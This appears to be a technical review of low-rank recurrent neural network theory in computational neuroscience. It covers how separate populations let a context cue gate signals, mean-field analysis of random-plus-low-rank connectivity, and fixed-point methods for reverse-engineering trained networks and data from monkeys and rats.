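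A single zero-mean Gaussian population could not solve the task in this way, because one gain would multiply both couplings. A cue could scale A and B together but never change their ratio. Márton, Zhou and Rajan also note in *Linking task structure and neural network dynamics* that inputs modulate the dynamics of an undifferentiated network in unison, but can modulate different parts of the dynamics differently when the network has separate groups.

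### Predicting the effect of silencing units

The circuit also predicts what happens when an experimenter silences a population. Silenced units contribute nothing to the sums, and the other population keeps its gain as long as the cue is what sets it. Setting one population's contribution to zero gives the following couplings:

| Cue | Silenced | Signal A | Signal B | Self-coupling | Memory of past input fades with |
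|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | no decay |
| A | population 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 τ |
| A | population 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 10 τ |
| B | none | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | no decay |
| B | population 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 τ |
| B | population 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 τ |

Silencing population 1 stops the network from making decisions about A. The network can still make decisions about B, but it loses early evidence sooner. Silencing a random half of all the units instead halves every coupling, so the network still weights the cued signal nine to one, but its memory fades with a time constant of 2τ.

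The memory is lost because this example spreads the self-coupling over both populations. Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues trained rank-one networks on the same task and found one with a different structure. It had three active populations, each controlling a single effective coupling, and a fourth group of units that played no role. In a network like that, silencing the population that carries signal A should leave the memory intact. The result of the experiment therefore depends on the network as well as the task, so one has to identify the populations in each particular network.

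A change in a unit's gain also does not prove that the task depends on that unit. Dubreuil and colleagues trained a network on a multisensory task, which requires adding up evidence from two senses, and then made its context inputs five times stronger. This pushed some units towards saturation, and their responses to the stimuli began to vary with context. Silencing the units most selective for context impaired performance about as much as silencing random ones. In the context-dependent task, where the selection relies on gain, silencing such units impaired performance more than silencing random ones.

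### Which tasks need more than one population

The worked example shows that two populations are enough for the context-dependent task, but a trained network might solve it differently. To check, Dubreuil and colleagues trained low-rank networks and then redrew their connectivity. They fitted a single Gaussian to the units' entries on all the vectors and drew new entries for every unit from it. The new network had nearly the same overlaps as the original but none of its finer structure. If it still performed the task, the overlaps were sufficient; if not, they fitted a mixture of Gaussians and redrew each population separately.

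In the worked example, the redrawn network fails the test. A single Gaussian fitted to both populations preserves every overlap across the whole network, including the overlap of 1 with each signal and the overlap of 2 between n and m. But each cue's large input weights are now spread over all the units, and the average gain is about 0.14 whichever cue is on. Both signals then have a coupling of 0.14 in either context, and the self-coupling falls to 0.28. As a result, the network neither selects a signal nor remembers it.

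Valente, Dubreuil and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling the roles of dimensionality and cell populations in neural computations*, an early presentation of this work, list the smallest rank and number of populations they found for five tasks:

| Task | What the network does | Rank | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual decision | Adds up one noisy signal | 1 | 1 |
| Multisensory decision | Adds up evidence from two senses | 1 | 1 |
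| Delayed comparison | Compares two frequencies separated by a delay | 2 | 1 |
| Context-dependent decision | Adds up whichever of two signals the cue selects | 1 | 2 |
| Delayed match-to-sample | Reports whether two items separated by a delay are the same | 2 | 2 |

Rank and the number of populations vary independently across these tasks. The delayed comparison needs a second latent variable because the network has to hold the first frequency and also compute a difference, though a single population can do both. The context-dependent decision needs only one running total, but the way inputs reach that total has to change with the context.

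In the match-to-sample task, the network uses gain to change how its two latent variables act on each other, which lets it respond to the second item differently depending on the first. In the network that Dubreuil and colleagues analysed, item A changed the gain of one population, which introduced negative feedback from κ_2 to κ_1. This turned a flow with stable fixed points into one with a limit cycle, a closed loop that the activity follows repeatedly. The activity therefore takes a different path while item A is present than it does under item B, and its end point depends on where the first item left it.

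The redrawing test is limited evidence that a task needs populations. A network redrawn from a single Gaussian might fail because the fit was imperfect, even if another single Gaussian would work. Dubreuil and colleagues addressed this for the context-dependent task by training networks of higher rank, fitting one Gaussian to them and then training the fitted distribution further. Networks drawn from this single population still did not reach good accuracy. For the match-to-sample task, the fitted statistics were not quite enough even with two populations, so they had to train that distribution further too. The test also compares only Gaussian descriptions, so a network that needs two Gaussian populations might have a continuous, non-Gaussian spread of entries that two clusters only approximate.

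### Gating in the auditory cortex

*Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* applies the method to recordings from rats. The rats heard a warbling tone from two speakers while one of the speakers also played a noise. In some blocks of trials they had to respond to the pitch of the tone, and in others to the side the noise came from. The primary auditory cortex represented both features in both kinds of block, along a common direction in its activity. When a feature was relevant, activity also moved along an additional direction. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex contained only the relevant feature.

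Barbosa and colleagues then trained a network on a similar task. They fixed the stimulus input weights and the readout weights at random values and trained only the context inputs and the recurrent connections. A rank-one network learned the task. When they resampled its connectivity, they needed at least three populations to come close to the original performance. Population A passed on stimulus A in the context where that stimulus mattered, population B did the same for stimulus B, and the gain of the third population did not depend on context.

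The mechanism is the same as in the worked example. In context A, strong context inputs push the units of population B to a flat part of their input-output function, where they fire more but respond less to a stimulus. In context B, the same units operate on a steeper part of that function.

The experimenters could not measure the connectivity or gains of neurons in a living rat with this kind of recording, so they needed an observable sign of them. In the network, units with low gain had high firing rates, so each gating population should fire less before the stimulus in the context it prefers. The recordings showed a similar division of neurons in the auditory cortex. This supports the model, since nobody had chosen the network's weights to produce that pattern, but the firing rate before a stimulus is an indirect measure of gain, and other changes in input could also alter that rate.

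Another model added a prefrontal region whose signals set the gains in the auditory region. The relevant stimulus then reached the prefrontal region in each context, although the connections between the two regions did not change.

### A second latent variable instead of a second population

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic had earlier designed a network for context-dependent integration with two latent variables instead of one. Beiran and colleagues count this work among the studies of a single Gaussian population, so no cue could lower the gain of the units for one signal without also lowering it for the other. With zero-mean entries, the same average gain multiplies all the couplings at any moment, so selection has to depend on where the activity lies in the plane of the two latent variables.

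The circle of fixed points described earlier, with a radius of 1.34, is an idealised example of selection by position. Suppose signal A pushes along κ_1 and signal B along κ_2. When the activity is at (0, 1.34), signal A moves it along the circle, where nothing pushes it back, so the network adds up small inputs from A. Signal B pushes it off the circle, and this displacement fades with a time constant of about 1.4τ. A brief cue that moves the activity to (1.34, 0) swaps the signals' roles. The average gain is one half everywhere on the circle, so moving between these two points does not change it.

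Two networks can perform the same selection with different connectivity, and the difference is visible in the circuit. With two populations, the couplings change with the cue. With one population and two latent variables, the input couplings are the same in both contexts, so the selection must be explained by the flow around the state that the activity reaches under each cue. Networks of higher rank can also change how the recurrent dynamics process a signal after it enters, which is not possible with a single latent variable.

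The hand-designed network is hard to reconcile with the finding that a single population is not accurate enough at higher rank. Further training of the fitted distribution may not have reached the solution that Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic constructed, or their network may be less accurate than Dubreuil and colleagues required. Until someone scores both kinds of network on the same version of the task, the safer claim is that trained networks tend to have separate populations. Valente, Pillow and Ostojic later found the gain mechanism in a full-rank network too.

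### A few variables can behave in complicated ways

The circuits so far have been easy to interpret partly because they contain few populations. A network with one zero-mean Gaussian population has at most two stable fixed points, and this limit follows from the gain. As at rank one, each real eigenvalue λ of the table of overlaps that exceeds 1 creates a pair of fixed points, where the average gain is 1/λ. If the eigenvalues are 2 and 1.5, the average gain at the pair belonging to 1.5 is 0.67. A disturbance along the other eigenvector is then multiplied by 2 × 0.67 = 1.33 each time it goes around the loop, so it grows and the activity moves away from the fixed point. Only the pair belonging to the largest eigenvalue is stable, whatever the network's rank.

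Adding a second population removes the restriction even at rank one. Beiran and colleagues constructed a network in which half the units have an overlap of −10 between n and m and the other half have an overlap of 4.5. The entries of m have a variance of 1.98 in the negative population and 0.02 in the positive one, so the negative population saturates much sooner as κ grows. Near zero, both gains are close to 1 and the self-coupling is ½(−10 + 4.5) = −2.75, which makes zero a stable state. Further from zero, the negative population contributes little and the positive one dominates the self-coupling. Solving the equation with these values gives two more stable states at about ±6.5, with thresholds at about ±2.9. The effect of a weak input therefore fades, but an input that pushes κ past a threshold leaves a lasting memory.

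Symmetric arrangements of populations produce more states. A rank-two network had six stable states when the mean entries of its six populations lay at the corners of a hexagon. A rank-three network with eight populations at the corners of a cube also had six, and eight more appeared when Beiran and colleagues increased the overlap between the output and selection vectors. These eight are mixtures of the three stored patterns. Hopfield's memory network, a special case of this design, is known for the same kind of unwanted memories. Although the connectivity is very orderly, whether the mixtures exist depends on the strength of the overlap and isn't obvious from the arrangement of the populations.

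Beiran and colleagues prove that, with enough populations, a rank-R network with a constant input can approximate any R-dimensional dynamical system arbitrarily closely within a bounded region, if the system's rates of change are bounded and piecewise continuous and φ is not a polynomial. They treat the latent equation as a feedforward network with one hidden layer, for which such a theorem already existed. The proof does not give the number of populations a given system requires or a way to find their statistics.

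They therefore also provide a method for finding the statistics. The method sets the populations' statistics on m and the input vector at random, then uses linear regression to choose the statistics on n so that the flow matches the target at a set of points. They tried it on the Van der Pol oscillator, a system of two equations that produces a lopsided rhythm, matching the flow on a 30 × 30 grid. Fifteen populations reproduced the oscillation with some errors in its shape and frequency, and the error kept falling as they added populations. The regression also needed a penalty on large values, because without it the solutions relied on overlaps so large that random sampling errors spoiled the dynamics, even with 2,000 units per population.

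Although this network has rank two, describing its connectivity takes many numbers. At rank two, the regression sets two means and four covariances for each population, which makes 90 numbers for 15 populations and 210 for the 35 populations of the larger version. The target has only one parameter. Someone given only the weights could calculate the flow exactly and recognise the oscillator from a plot, but the list of 90 numbers would not explain much better than the weights why the flow has that shape.

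Márton and colleagues suggest that a task's complexity may depend on the variety of connectivity structures it requires as well as on the rank. The context-dependent decision task fits this suggestion because it needs one latent variable, as simple perceptual decisions do, but more populations.

A network's flow can be drawn in full only up to rank three. A rank-three network can approximate the Lorenz equations, a chaotic three-variable system in which tiny differences in the starting state soon lead to very different paths, and its flow still fits in a three-dimensional drawing. At rank four, a grid with 30 points per axis contains 810,000 arrows, and any drawing has to leave out at least one variable. A point that looks fixed in such a drawing may be moving along the missing axis. Each context cue also changes the gains and therefore the entire flow, so an investigator has to examine the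 flow again for every cue.

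## Low-rank structure inside random full-rank connectivity

The simplest full-rank matrix with low-rank structure is the sum J = gχ + P. The entries of χ are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/N, g sets the strength of this random part, and P is a low-rank matrix, for example one with entries m_i n_j / N. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic built their theory on this model. The exact reduction to a few latent variables fails for any g above zero, but in large networks a few equations still describe the activity.

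The low-rank structure is almost invisible in the individual weights. For example, we can add a random part with g = 0.8 to the earlier bistable network, where m has variance one and its overlap with n is 2. With 1,000 units, a typical random weight is about 0.025 and a typical structured weight is about 0.002, so the structure accounts for less than 1% of the variance of the weights.

The low-rank structure is easy to see in the eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix scales the patterns whose direction it preserves. In a large network, the eigenvalues of gχ fill a disc of radius g around zero in the complex plane. Adding P leaves the disc in place and puts one isolated eigenvalue, called an outlier, at 2, the value of the overlap. The structured weights are small, but they produce the outlier because their contributions add up along m, while those of the random weights mostly cancel.

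### Why the equations for κ no longer close

Without external input, the current of each unit splits into a structured part and a remainder, x_i = κ m_i + r_i. Substituting this into the network equation gives

```
τ dκ/dt   = −κ + (1/N) Σ_i n_i φ( m_i κ + r_i )
τ dr_i/dt = −r_i + g Σ_j χ_ij φ( m_j κ + r_j )
```

When g is zero, every r_i decays and the first line depends on κ alone. When g is positive, the random connections turn any pattern of firing rates into input along all the other directions. This input keeps r from decaying to zero, and r changes the firing rates that drive κ. Solving for κ therefore requires solving for all the r_i as well, which takes N + 1 equations, compared with N in the original network.

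### What averaging recovers

Mean-field theory replaces the random inputs to the N units with their statistics. Each random input is a sum of many small terms, so in a large network it is approximately Gaussian across draws of the random matrix χ. Its mean is zero, and its variance is g² times the average squared firing rate, which is the same for every unit. The random inputs to two units are uncorrelated because their weights come from different rows of χ.

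This argument treats the firing rates as independent of the weights that multiply them, which cannot be exactly true in a network with loops. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic show that the assumption is self-consistent, since uncorrelated activity produces uncorrelated inputs, which in turn produce uncorrelated activity.

For vectors with zero-mean Gaussian entries, the steady states then satisfy two equations:

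```
κ = σ_nm κ ⟨φ′⟩
Δ = g² ⟨φ²⟩ + σ_m² κ²
```

Δ is the variance of the currents across units, and σ_m² is the variance of the entries of m. The averages are over a Gaussian distribution with variance Δ. The first equation describes the feedback loop from the bistable example, and the second adds the variance that the random part of the connectivity contributes.

With an overlap of 2, the first equation again requires an average gain of one half at any nonzero κ. This fixes Δ at about 1.79 whatever the value of g. For tanh units the average squared rate is one minus the average gain, also one half, so κ² = 1.79 − g²/2. The random part takes over a growing share of a fixed amount of variance:

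| g | κ | Share of variance from the random part | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.34 | 0% | Two steady states |
| 0.8 | 1.21 | 18% | Two steady states |
| 1.2 | 1.03 | 40% | Two steady states |
| 1.6 | 0.71 | 72% | Two steady states |
| 1.65 to 1.95 | 0.65 falling to 0 | rising to 100% | Two chaotic states |
| above 1.95 | 0 | 100% | Unstructured chaos |

At g = 1.6, nearly three-quarters of the variance lies outside the direction of m, so a recording would look high-dimensional. The network still stores one of two values, and two equations are enough to explain how it does this.

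### From decay to chaos

The last two rows of the table involve a second kind of instability, which occurs when g exceeds 1. Activity then grows from rest along many random directions at once and becomes chaotic, fluctuating irregularly without end. When the overlap exceeds 1, by contrast, activity grows from rest along one direction, close to m, and settles into one of two states.

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic map the outcomes in a diagram with g on one axis and the overlap on the other:

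- When both are below 1, all activity decays.
- When the overlap is above 1 and g is not too large, the network has two steady states with opposite signs of κ.
- When the two are comparable and large enough, the network has two chaotic states. Every unit fluctuates, but around an average proportional to its entry on m, so the sign of κ is still a memory.
- When the random part dominates, κ is zero and the fluctuations show no trace of m.

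A steady state can remain stable with g above 1 because saturation lowers the gain of the units, which also weakens the effect of the random connections. The state becomes chaotic only when g² times the average squared gain reaches 1, which happens at about g = 1.65 for an overlap of 2. Describing the chaotic states requires a third equation, for the part of the variance that comes from fluctuations over time. External input tends to suppress the chaos.

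The low-rank part can still perform computations in the presence of the random part. For the task of responding to stimulus A but not to stimulus B, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic set the selection vector equal to the input vector of A and the output vector equal to the readout weights. Stimulus A then drives κ, which drives the output. The random part adds an error to the output that shrinks as 1/√N, because the readout averages over all N units. In a simulated network of 3,500 units that responded to a step of input, the two main dimensions of the average activity lay in the plane of m and the input vector, as the theory predicts.

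### What the average leaves out

The theory assumes that P is weak, with entries of order 1/N, and independent of χ. It also describes an average over random draws of χ, whereas someone reverse-engineering a network has only one draw.

The average predicts κ well, because κ sums over all the units and varies little from one large network to another, but it is less reliable for single units. In the network with an overlap of 2 and g = 0.8, a unit with an entry of 0.3 on m has a predicted current of 0.36, but the random part shifts the current by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.57. The actual current therefore has roughly a one-in-four chance of being negative. The theory gives the spread of these shifts but cannot predict the shift for a particular unit.

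The actual weights can supply part of what is missing. Shao and Ostojic (2023), in *Relating local connectivity and global dynamics in recurrent excitatory-inhibitory networks*, studied networks in which the average weight of a connection depends only on whether the sending neuron is excitatory or inhibitory. The matrix of average weights has rank one, and the deviations from it form a random full-rank matrix Z. They approximated the whole matrix by a single rank-one term, built from the eigenvectors of the outlying eigenvalue. To first order, the output vector of this term is the original output vector m plus a correction, Zm/λ, where λ is the eigenvalue of the average matrix. The correction is m passed once through that network's random connections and divided by λ. It predicted the entries for individual units accurately when the strength of the random part was well below 1, but underestimated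 their spread when the random part was stronger.

Even when P and χ are independent, their effects on an active network are not, because each unit's gain depends on its current and therefore on the particular χ. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic found that the outlier determining the stability of a nonzero state differed significantly from the value given by the low-rank part alone. Shuffling the random part removed the difference. To predict the outlier correctly, they had to extend the mean-field theory to follow the responses of κ and the variance together.

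### When the structure depends on the random part

Independence is a strong assumption for trained networks, because training adjusts weights around a random matrix that is already there. Schuessler, Dubreuil and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of random recurrent networks with correlated low-rank structure*, dropped it for a rank-one P whose selection vector depends on χ. They describe the dependence by a series of overlaps:

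```
θ_k = (1/N) nᵀ (gχ)^k m
```

The first, θ_0, is the ordinary overlap of n and m. The next, θ_1, measures how strongly n overlaps with m after m has passed once through the random connections, θ_2 after two passes, and so on. If n is independent of χ, a single pass destroys any overlap in a large network, and only θ_0 remains. In general the outliers λ of the full matrix satisfy

```
λ = θ_0 + θ_1/λ + θ_2/λ² + …
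```

Suppose θ_0 is zero, θ_1 is 2.25 and the other θs are zero. The outliers are then 1.5 and −1.5. Since 1.5 is above 1, the network has two stable states, even though its output vector m and selection vector n are perpendicular. The feedback loop runs from m through the random connections to n and back to m. Someone who measured only the overlap of m and n would wrongly conclude that the network cannot store a memory.

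The earlier mean-field theory fails here because it omits the overlap between n and the random input. Schuessler and colleagues keep this term and expand it by repeatedly replacing the firing rates with the currents times the average gain, then substituting the fixed-point equation for the currents. Each pass through the random connections adds another factor of the average gain, and the series has the same form as the equation for the outliers, with λ equal to 1/⟨φ′⟩. Every real outlier above 1 therefore corresponds to a pair of fixed points whose average gain is 1/λ, so one can count the fixed points of the nonlinear network from the eigenvalues of its weight matrix.

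As in low-rank networks with a single Gaussian population, only the pair of fixed points corresponding to the largest outlier can be stable. In a simulated network of 1,000 units with two outliers above 1, every trajectory ended at the larger fixed point or its mirror image. A rank-one term can also produce a pair of complex outliers. If their real part is greater than any real outlier, the fixed points are unstable, and in simulations the activity settled into an oscillation. Without correlations, P must have rank two to produce either a second pair of fixed points or an oscillation.

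Schuessler and colleagues then built a rank-two P, independent of χ, with the same two outliers as their correlated rank-one example. The predicted eigenvalues at the fixed points were identical, but the fixed points lay in different places. With a rank-one P, they must lie on a single curve through the activity space, and for g up to 0.5 the correlation between any two points on the same side of the curve was at least 90%. With the rank-two P, the fixed points were nearly perpendicular. Networks whose structure differs in rank can thus have the same stability properties but quite different stored states.

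Random connections can reduce the size of the structured part needed to produce an outlier eigenvalue. The smallest rank-one term that produces a single outlier λ has size √(λ² − g²), where size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For an outlier of 1.5, this size falls from 1.5 without random connections to 1.27 at g = 0.8. The required size grows exponentially with the number of outliers. In a network of 1,000 units with g = 0.8, the asymptotic formula gives a size of about 23 for four outliers between 1.5 and 2.25. The structured part is then no longer weak compared with the random part, which has a size of 25.

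The limit of one stable pair comes from the Gaussian assumption and does not hold for trained networks in general. Schuessler and colleagues cite Rivkind and Barak's earlier analysis of echo-state networks, whose trained vectors need not be Gaussian. In those networks, each fixed point also had its own outlier, but several fixed points were stable at once. Schuessler and colleagues regard the Gaussian assumption as severely restricting the solutions their theory can describe.

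In cortex, the strength of the connection from one neuron to another tends to be correlated with the strength of the connection back. Shao and Ostojic show that such reciprocal correlations within the random part shift the outlier through θ_2, because activity can return to the unit it came from after two passes through the random connections. If the overlap is 0.95, g is 0.6 and every pair of opposite connections has a correlation of 0.5, the outlier moves to about 1.1. For tanh units, this creates two stable states that the average connectivity alone could not support.

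### Deleting connections

Neurons connect to only a fraction of their neighbours, so a low-rank model of a brain circuit must still work when most of its weights are removed. Herbert and Ostojic deleted a random fraction s of the connections in rank-one networks. The resulting full-rank matrix is the sum of (1 − s)P, where P is the original rank-one matrix, and a remainder whose entries average zero. The outlier eigenvalue shrinks to (1 − s)σ_nm, and the remainder adds a disc of eigenvalues with radius σ²√(s(1 − s)/N), where σ² is the variance of the entries of m and of n.

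In one of their examples, with 1,000 units, σ² is 16 and the overlap is 4. Deleting half the connections leaves an outlier of 2 and a disc of radius 0.25. The disc is largest at this point, because further deletions also shrink the remainder. When three-quarters of the connections are gone, the outlier falls to 1 and the memory disappears because the structure has become too weak. The disc's radius is still well below the outlier. Strengthening the surviving connections can restore the outlier, but it also enlarges the disc.

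Without external input, sparse networks have the same regimes of decay, structured activity and chaos as networks with an added random part, but the two respond differently to input. When Herbert and Ostojic raised g from 0 to 1 in a dense network, activity along m stayed the same while the overall activity spread into more dimensions. As they removed connections instead of raising g, activity along m fell towards zero, and the number of dimensions rose and then fell.

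They also tested networks on detecting whether the average of a noisy signal exceeded a threshold. A network of 2,000 units that kept only 200 connections per unit performed the task accurately, with an outlier of 8 and a disc of radius 1.3. Removing more connections made the network respond to weaker signals, but increasing the overlap to hold the outlier at 8 cancelled this change. In dense networks with the same outlier, performance declined only when g exceeded 3. These results apply to random deletion. If the choice of connections depended on m and n, the remainder could have its own structure.

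### Singular values that fall off gradually

In the networks above, one or two terms are much stronger than the unstructured remainder, but real connectivity may have no such gap. Clark and colleagues analysed the wiring of 18,028 neurons in the central brain of the fruit fly and found that the singular values decline smoothly, but faster than those of a random matrix. They measure this with the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the squared singular values, divided by the sum of their fourth powers. As a fraction of the number of neurons, it is 0.18 in the fly and 0.5 in a matrix of independent random weights. The fly's connectivity is therefore low-rank in the sense that fewer terms dominate than would by chance, but 18% of 18,028 is more than 3,000 terms, far too many to study as separate latent variables.

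To model such matrices, Clark and colleagues add up M random rank-one terms of different strengths D, with M proportional to the number of units N. The effective rank, as a fraction of N, is M/N multiplied by ⟨D²⟩²/⟨D⁴⟩. For 1,000 units and 100 terms of equal strength, it is 0.1. If half the terms have strength 1 and half have strength 3, it drops to 0.061, because the stronger terms dominate.

Their theory treats all the terms statistically and predicts how the network's spontaneous chaotic activity behaves. The dimension of the activity depends on both the effective rank and the variance of the weights, but how a typical unit fluctuates over time depends only on the variance. Two networks can therefore have activity of very different dimension even though recordings of single units look the same in both.

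Each unit sums thousands of small inputs, and the variance of the total depends on the size of the weights, whether or not other units receive related totals. Low effective rank correlates the totals of different units because all the recurrent input must lie along the dominant output vectors. Each pairwise correlation is small, but a network of N units has about N² of them, and together they determine the dimension of the activity. Detecting the structure therefore requires recording many units at once.

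The dependence on just two numbers holds when the output and selection vectors of each term are independent. In the fly they overlap, and Clark and colleagues extend the theory to show that these overlaps also shape the activity. The theory describes how many dimensions the activity has and how quickly it fluctuates, but it does not identify a small circuit of latent variables that performs a task. It is therefore less useful for reverse-engineering than the random-plus-low-rank model.

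Formal rank therefore matters less than whether one can treat the rest of the matrix statistically. One can test this by replacing the rest with a new random draw of the same variance. In the model of Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic, this would hardly change κ in a large network. In the example with perpendicular vectors and a θ_1 of 2.25, it would reduce θ_1 to nearly zero and erase the memory, even though the rank of the matrix, the vectors m and n, and the variance of the weights would not change.

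## Analysing a full-rank network through its fixed points

The theory of random connectivity with an added low-rank part assumes that both parts are known. The connectivity of a trained full-rank network is not divided this way, so researchers usually begin with its activity. In the standard method, which Sussillo and Barak introduced, they find the states where the activity stops or nearly stops changing, and approximate the dynamics near each one with linear equations.

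### Finding and classifying the points

Under constant input, the right-hand side of the network equation gives a velocity F(x) for every state x. Sussillo and Barak reduce it to a single number:

```
q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²
```

The function q is half the squared speed of the network's state, so it is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. An optimisation program starts from some state and adjusts it until q stops falling. Running the network would lead only to stable fixed points, and running it backwards would lead only to points that repel activity in every direction. Minimising q also finds saddles, which attract activity along some directions and repel it along others.

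Sussillo and Barak illustrate the search with a system of two variables:

```
dx_1/dt = (1 − x_1²) x_2
dx_2/dt = x_1/2 − x_2
```

The system has fixed points at (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). They can be classified by the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each rate of change with respect to each variable. At (0, 0) the Jacobian's rows are (0, 1) and (½, −1), and its eigenvalues are 0.37 and −1.37. A small disturbance grows along one direction and decays along the other, so this point is a saddle. The other two points are stable because both eigenvalues are −1 at each. Activity that starts near the saddle ends at one of these stable points, depending on which side it starts on.

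For a recurrent network, with time measured in units of τ, the Jacobian is

```
A_ij = −δ_ij + J_ij φ′(x_j)
```

where δ_ij is 1 if i equals j and 0 otherwise. It has N rows and N columns, and N eigenvalues. An eigenvalue near zero marks a direction along which activity stays where an input puts it, and a complex pair marks a rotation.

The function q can have many minima, so the search has to start from many states, usually taken from the network's trajectories. In the 1,000-unit network that remembers three signs, Sussillo and Barak used 600 starting states and found 26 fixed points. Eight were the stable memory states, and 16 were saddles with one unstable direction. The remaining two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. To test whether the saddles matter, they gradually strengthened an input pulse from zero. The activity passed closer and closer to a saddle until the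 pulse was strong enough to flip the memory.

The search also finds slow points, where q is small but not zero. A network of 100 units trained to output the average of its last two input pulses had a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, which let it hold two numbers at once. Activity on the sheet hardly moved over a normal trial of about 30 seconds. Sussillo and Barak then replaced the network with linear approximations around 2,000 slow points, always using the one nearest to the current state. These approximations stored the newest pulse with a mean squared error of 0.0067 relative to the full network. The error was about eleven times larger when they had to move the previous pulse to its new place in memory.

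The linear equations can be informative some distance from a fixed point. A 200-unit network that produced sine waves of 51 frequencies had an unstable fixed point in the middle of each oscillation, and the eigenvalues there closely matched the target frequency. But the linear equations could not account for the size of the wave, because an unstable linear oscillation grows forever. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) points out that, more generally, a linear approximation is valid only in a region without several isolated fixed points or transitions between them. Most memory and decision tasks involve such transitions.

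The search may also miss fixed points. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) notes that the method has produced insights in many applications but is not guaranteed to succeed, and that it can be unclear which fixed point to use for a given state.

### A line attractor for each context

The method's best-known result, on context-dependent decisions, comes from *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013). The researchers trained two monkeys to report either the motion or the colour of a cloud of dots, depending on a cue. They recorded from the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in selecting actions, and analysed 388 recordings of single neurons and 1,014 of small groups of neurons.

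The recordings gave little support to the common hypothesis that the brain filters out the irrelevant signal before it reaches this region. Strong motion that the monkey was ignoring shifted the activity further along the motion direction than moderate motion that it was using, but barely affected its choice. The directions representing motion, colour and choice also stayed largely the same across contexts, so context was not selecting a signal by turning its direction towards the choice direction. In one monkey the colour signal was ambiguous, and Mante and colleagues could neither accept nor reject early filtering of that signal.

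They then trained a recurrent network on an equivalent task, without constraining it to a particular solution. With the dots switched off and the context cue on, the search found a row of fixed points in each context. Each point had one eigenvalue close to zero and all the others strongly negative. The eigenvector for the near-zero eigenvalue pointed to the neighbouring fixed points, so the row approximated a line attractor, a line on which activity can rest at any point. The position of the activity along the line recorded the evidence so far, and the two ends were stable states for the two choices.

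A made-up system with three variables shows how the same input can move activity along such a line in one context and not in the other. Let c be the position on the line, a the motion signal and b the colour signal:

```
Motion context:       Colour context:
τ dc/dt =  a          τ dc/dt =  b
τ da/dt = −a          τ da/dt = −a
τ db/dt = −b          τ db/dt = −b
```

A brief pulse of motion raises a to 1 in either context and pushes the activity off the line. In the motion context, c rises by 1 while a decays, so the activity returns to the line one unit further along. In the colour context, a decays just as fast but c does not change.

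This difference appears in the eigenvectors of the Jacobian J. A right eigenvector v satisfies Jv = λv, and a left eigenvector w satisfies wᵀJ = λwᵀ, where λ is the eigenvalue. For the zero eigenvalue, the right eigenvector is (1, 0, 0) in both contexts and points along the line. The left eigenvector is (1, 1, 0) in the motion context and (1, 0, 1) in the colour context. Its dot product with a pulse is the distance the pulse eventually moves the activity along the line.

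Mante and colleagues call this left eigenvector the selection vector. It belongs to the linearised dynamics and changes with context, whereas the selection vector n of a low-rank network is a fixed part of the weights. In their trained network, the left eigenvector overlapped with the relevant input and was nearly perpendicular to the irrelevant one. This explains why only the relevant input had a lasting effect, even though both inputs bent the trajectories in either context.

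This explanation does not identify the connections responsible. The weights are the same in both contexts, so the two Jacobians can differ only because the cue changes the units' gains. Any of the N gains might change, and the eigenvectors alone do not show which units' gain changes rotate the left eigenvector, or what pattern in the weights makes those units important.

The network also does not establish how the monkeys solved the task. Its motion and colour signals lasted as long as the dots were shown, but the monkeys' signals faded earlier. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) fitted linear models to prefrontal activity in monkeys and found two mechanisms that fitted the data equally well. In one, context changed the recurrent dynamics, and in the other it subtly changed the inputs.

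### Motifs that recur across tasks

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, applied the method to networks trained on 15 tasks at once. The tasks included moving towards a stimulus or directly away from it, immediately or from memory, and judging whether two stimuli belonged to the same category. A separate input indicated which task to perform. Apart from noise, the inputs were constant within each period of a trial, so the researchers could search for fixed points in each period separately.

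They found arrangements of fixed points that served the same purpose in several tasks, and called these dynamical motifs:

| Motif | Use |
|---|---|
| Ring of fixed points | Remembering a direction |
| Two stable points | Remembering which of two categories a stimulus belonged to |
| Plane of fixed points | Remembering a stimulus's strength as well as its direction |
| Unstable point | Pushing activity away from the boundary between two categories |
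| Rotation of a ring | Turning a remembered direction into a response |

The rotation lets the network store a direction without responding too early. During the memory period, the ring lies perpendicular to the readout weights, so the stored direction does not affect the output. When the signal to wait ends, the ring turns towards the readout weights and the response appears.

To test whether two tasks shared a motif, Driscoll and colleagues changed the input for one task into the input for the other in steps of 0.05 and repeated the fixed-point search at every step. They followed the fixed point closest to where the activity ended. If it moved smoothly and kept its stability, they counted the motif as shared. The two category tasks passed this test. When they compared a task that required a delayed response away from a stimulus with one that required an immediate response towards a stimulus,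 the fixed point jumped to a distant location. A jump is weaker evidence against a shared motif than a smooth path is for one, because another route between the two inputs might avoid the jump.

The researchers also silenced clusters of units that were active in similar task periods. Removing one cluster impaired only tasks with a delayed response. The fixed points during the stimulus changed little, but the ring no longer turned properly towards the readout. Silencing the cluster therefore links the rotation to a group of units, though the boundaries between clusters depended on a somewhat arbitrary threshold.

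In a third test, Driscoll and colleagues froze all the recurrent weights and trained only the input weights for a new task, remembering a stimulus and then moving away from it. Networks already trained to move away from a visible stimulus and to move towards a remembered one learned the new task about as well and as quickly as networks trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that had not been trained to move away from a stimulus learned much more slowly or failed. Because the recurrent weights were frozen, the fast learners must have reused dynamics they already had.

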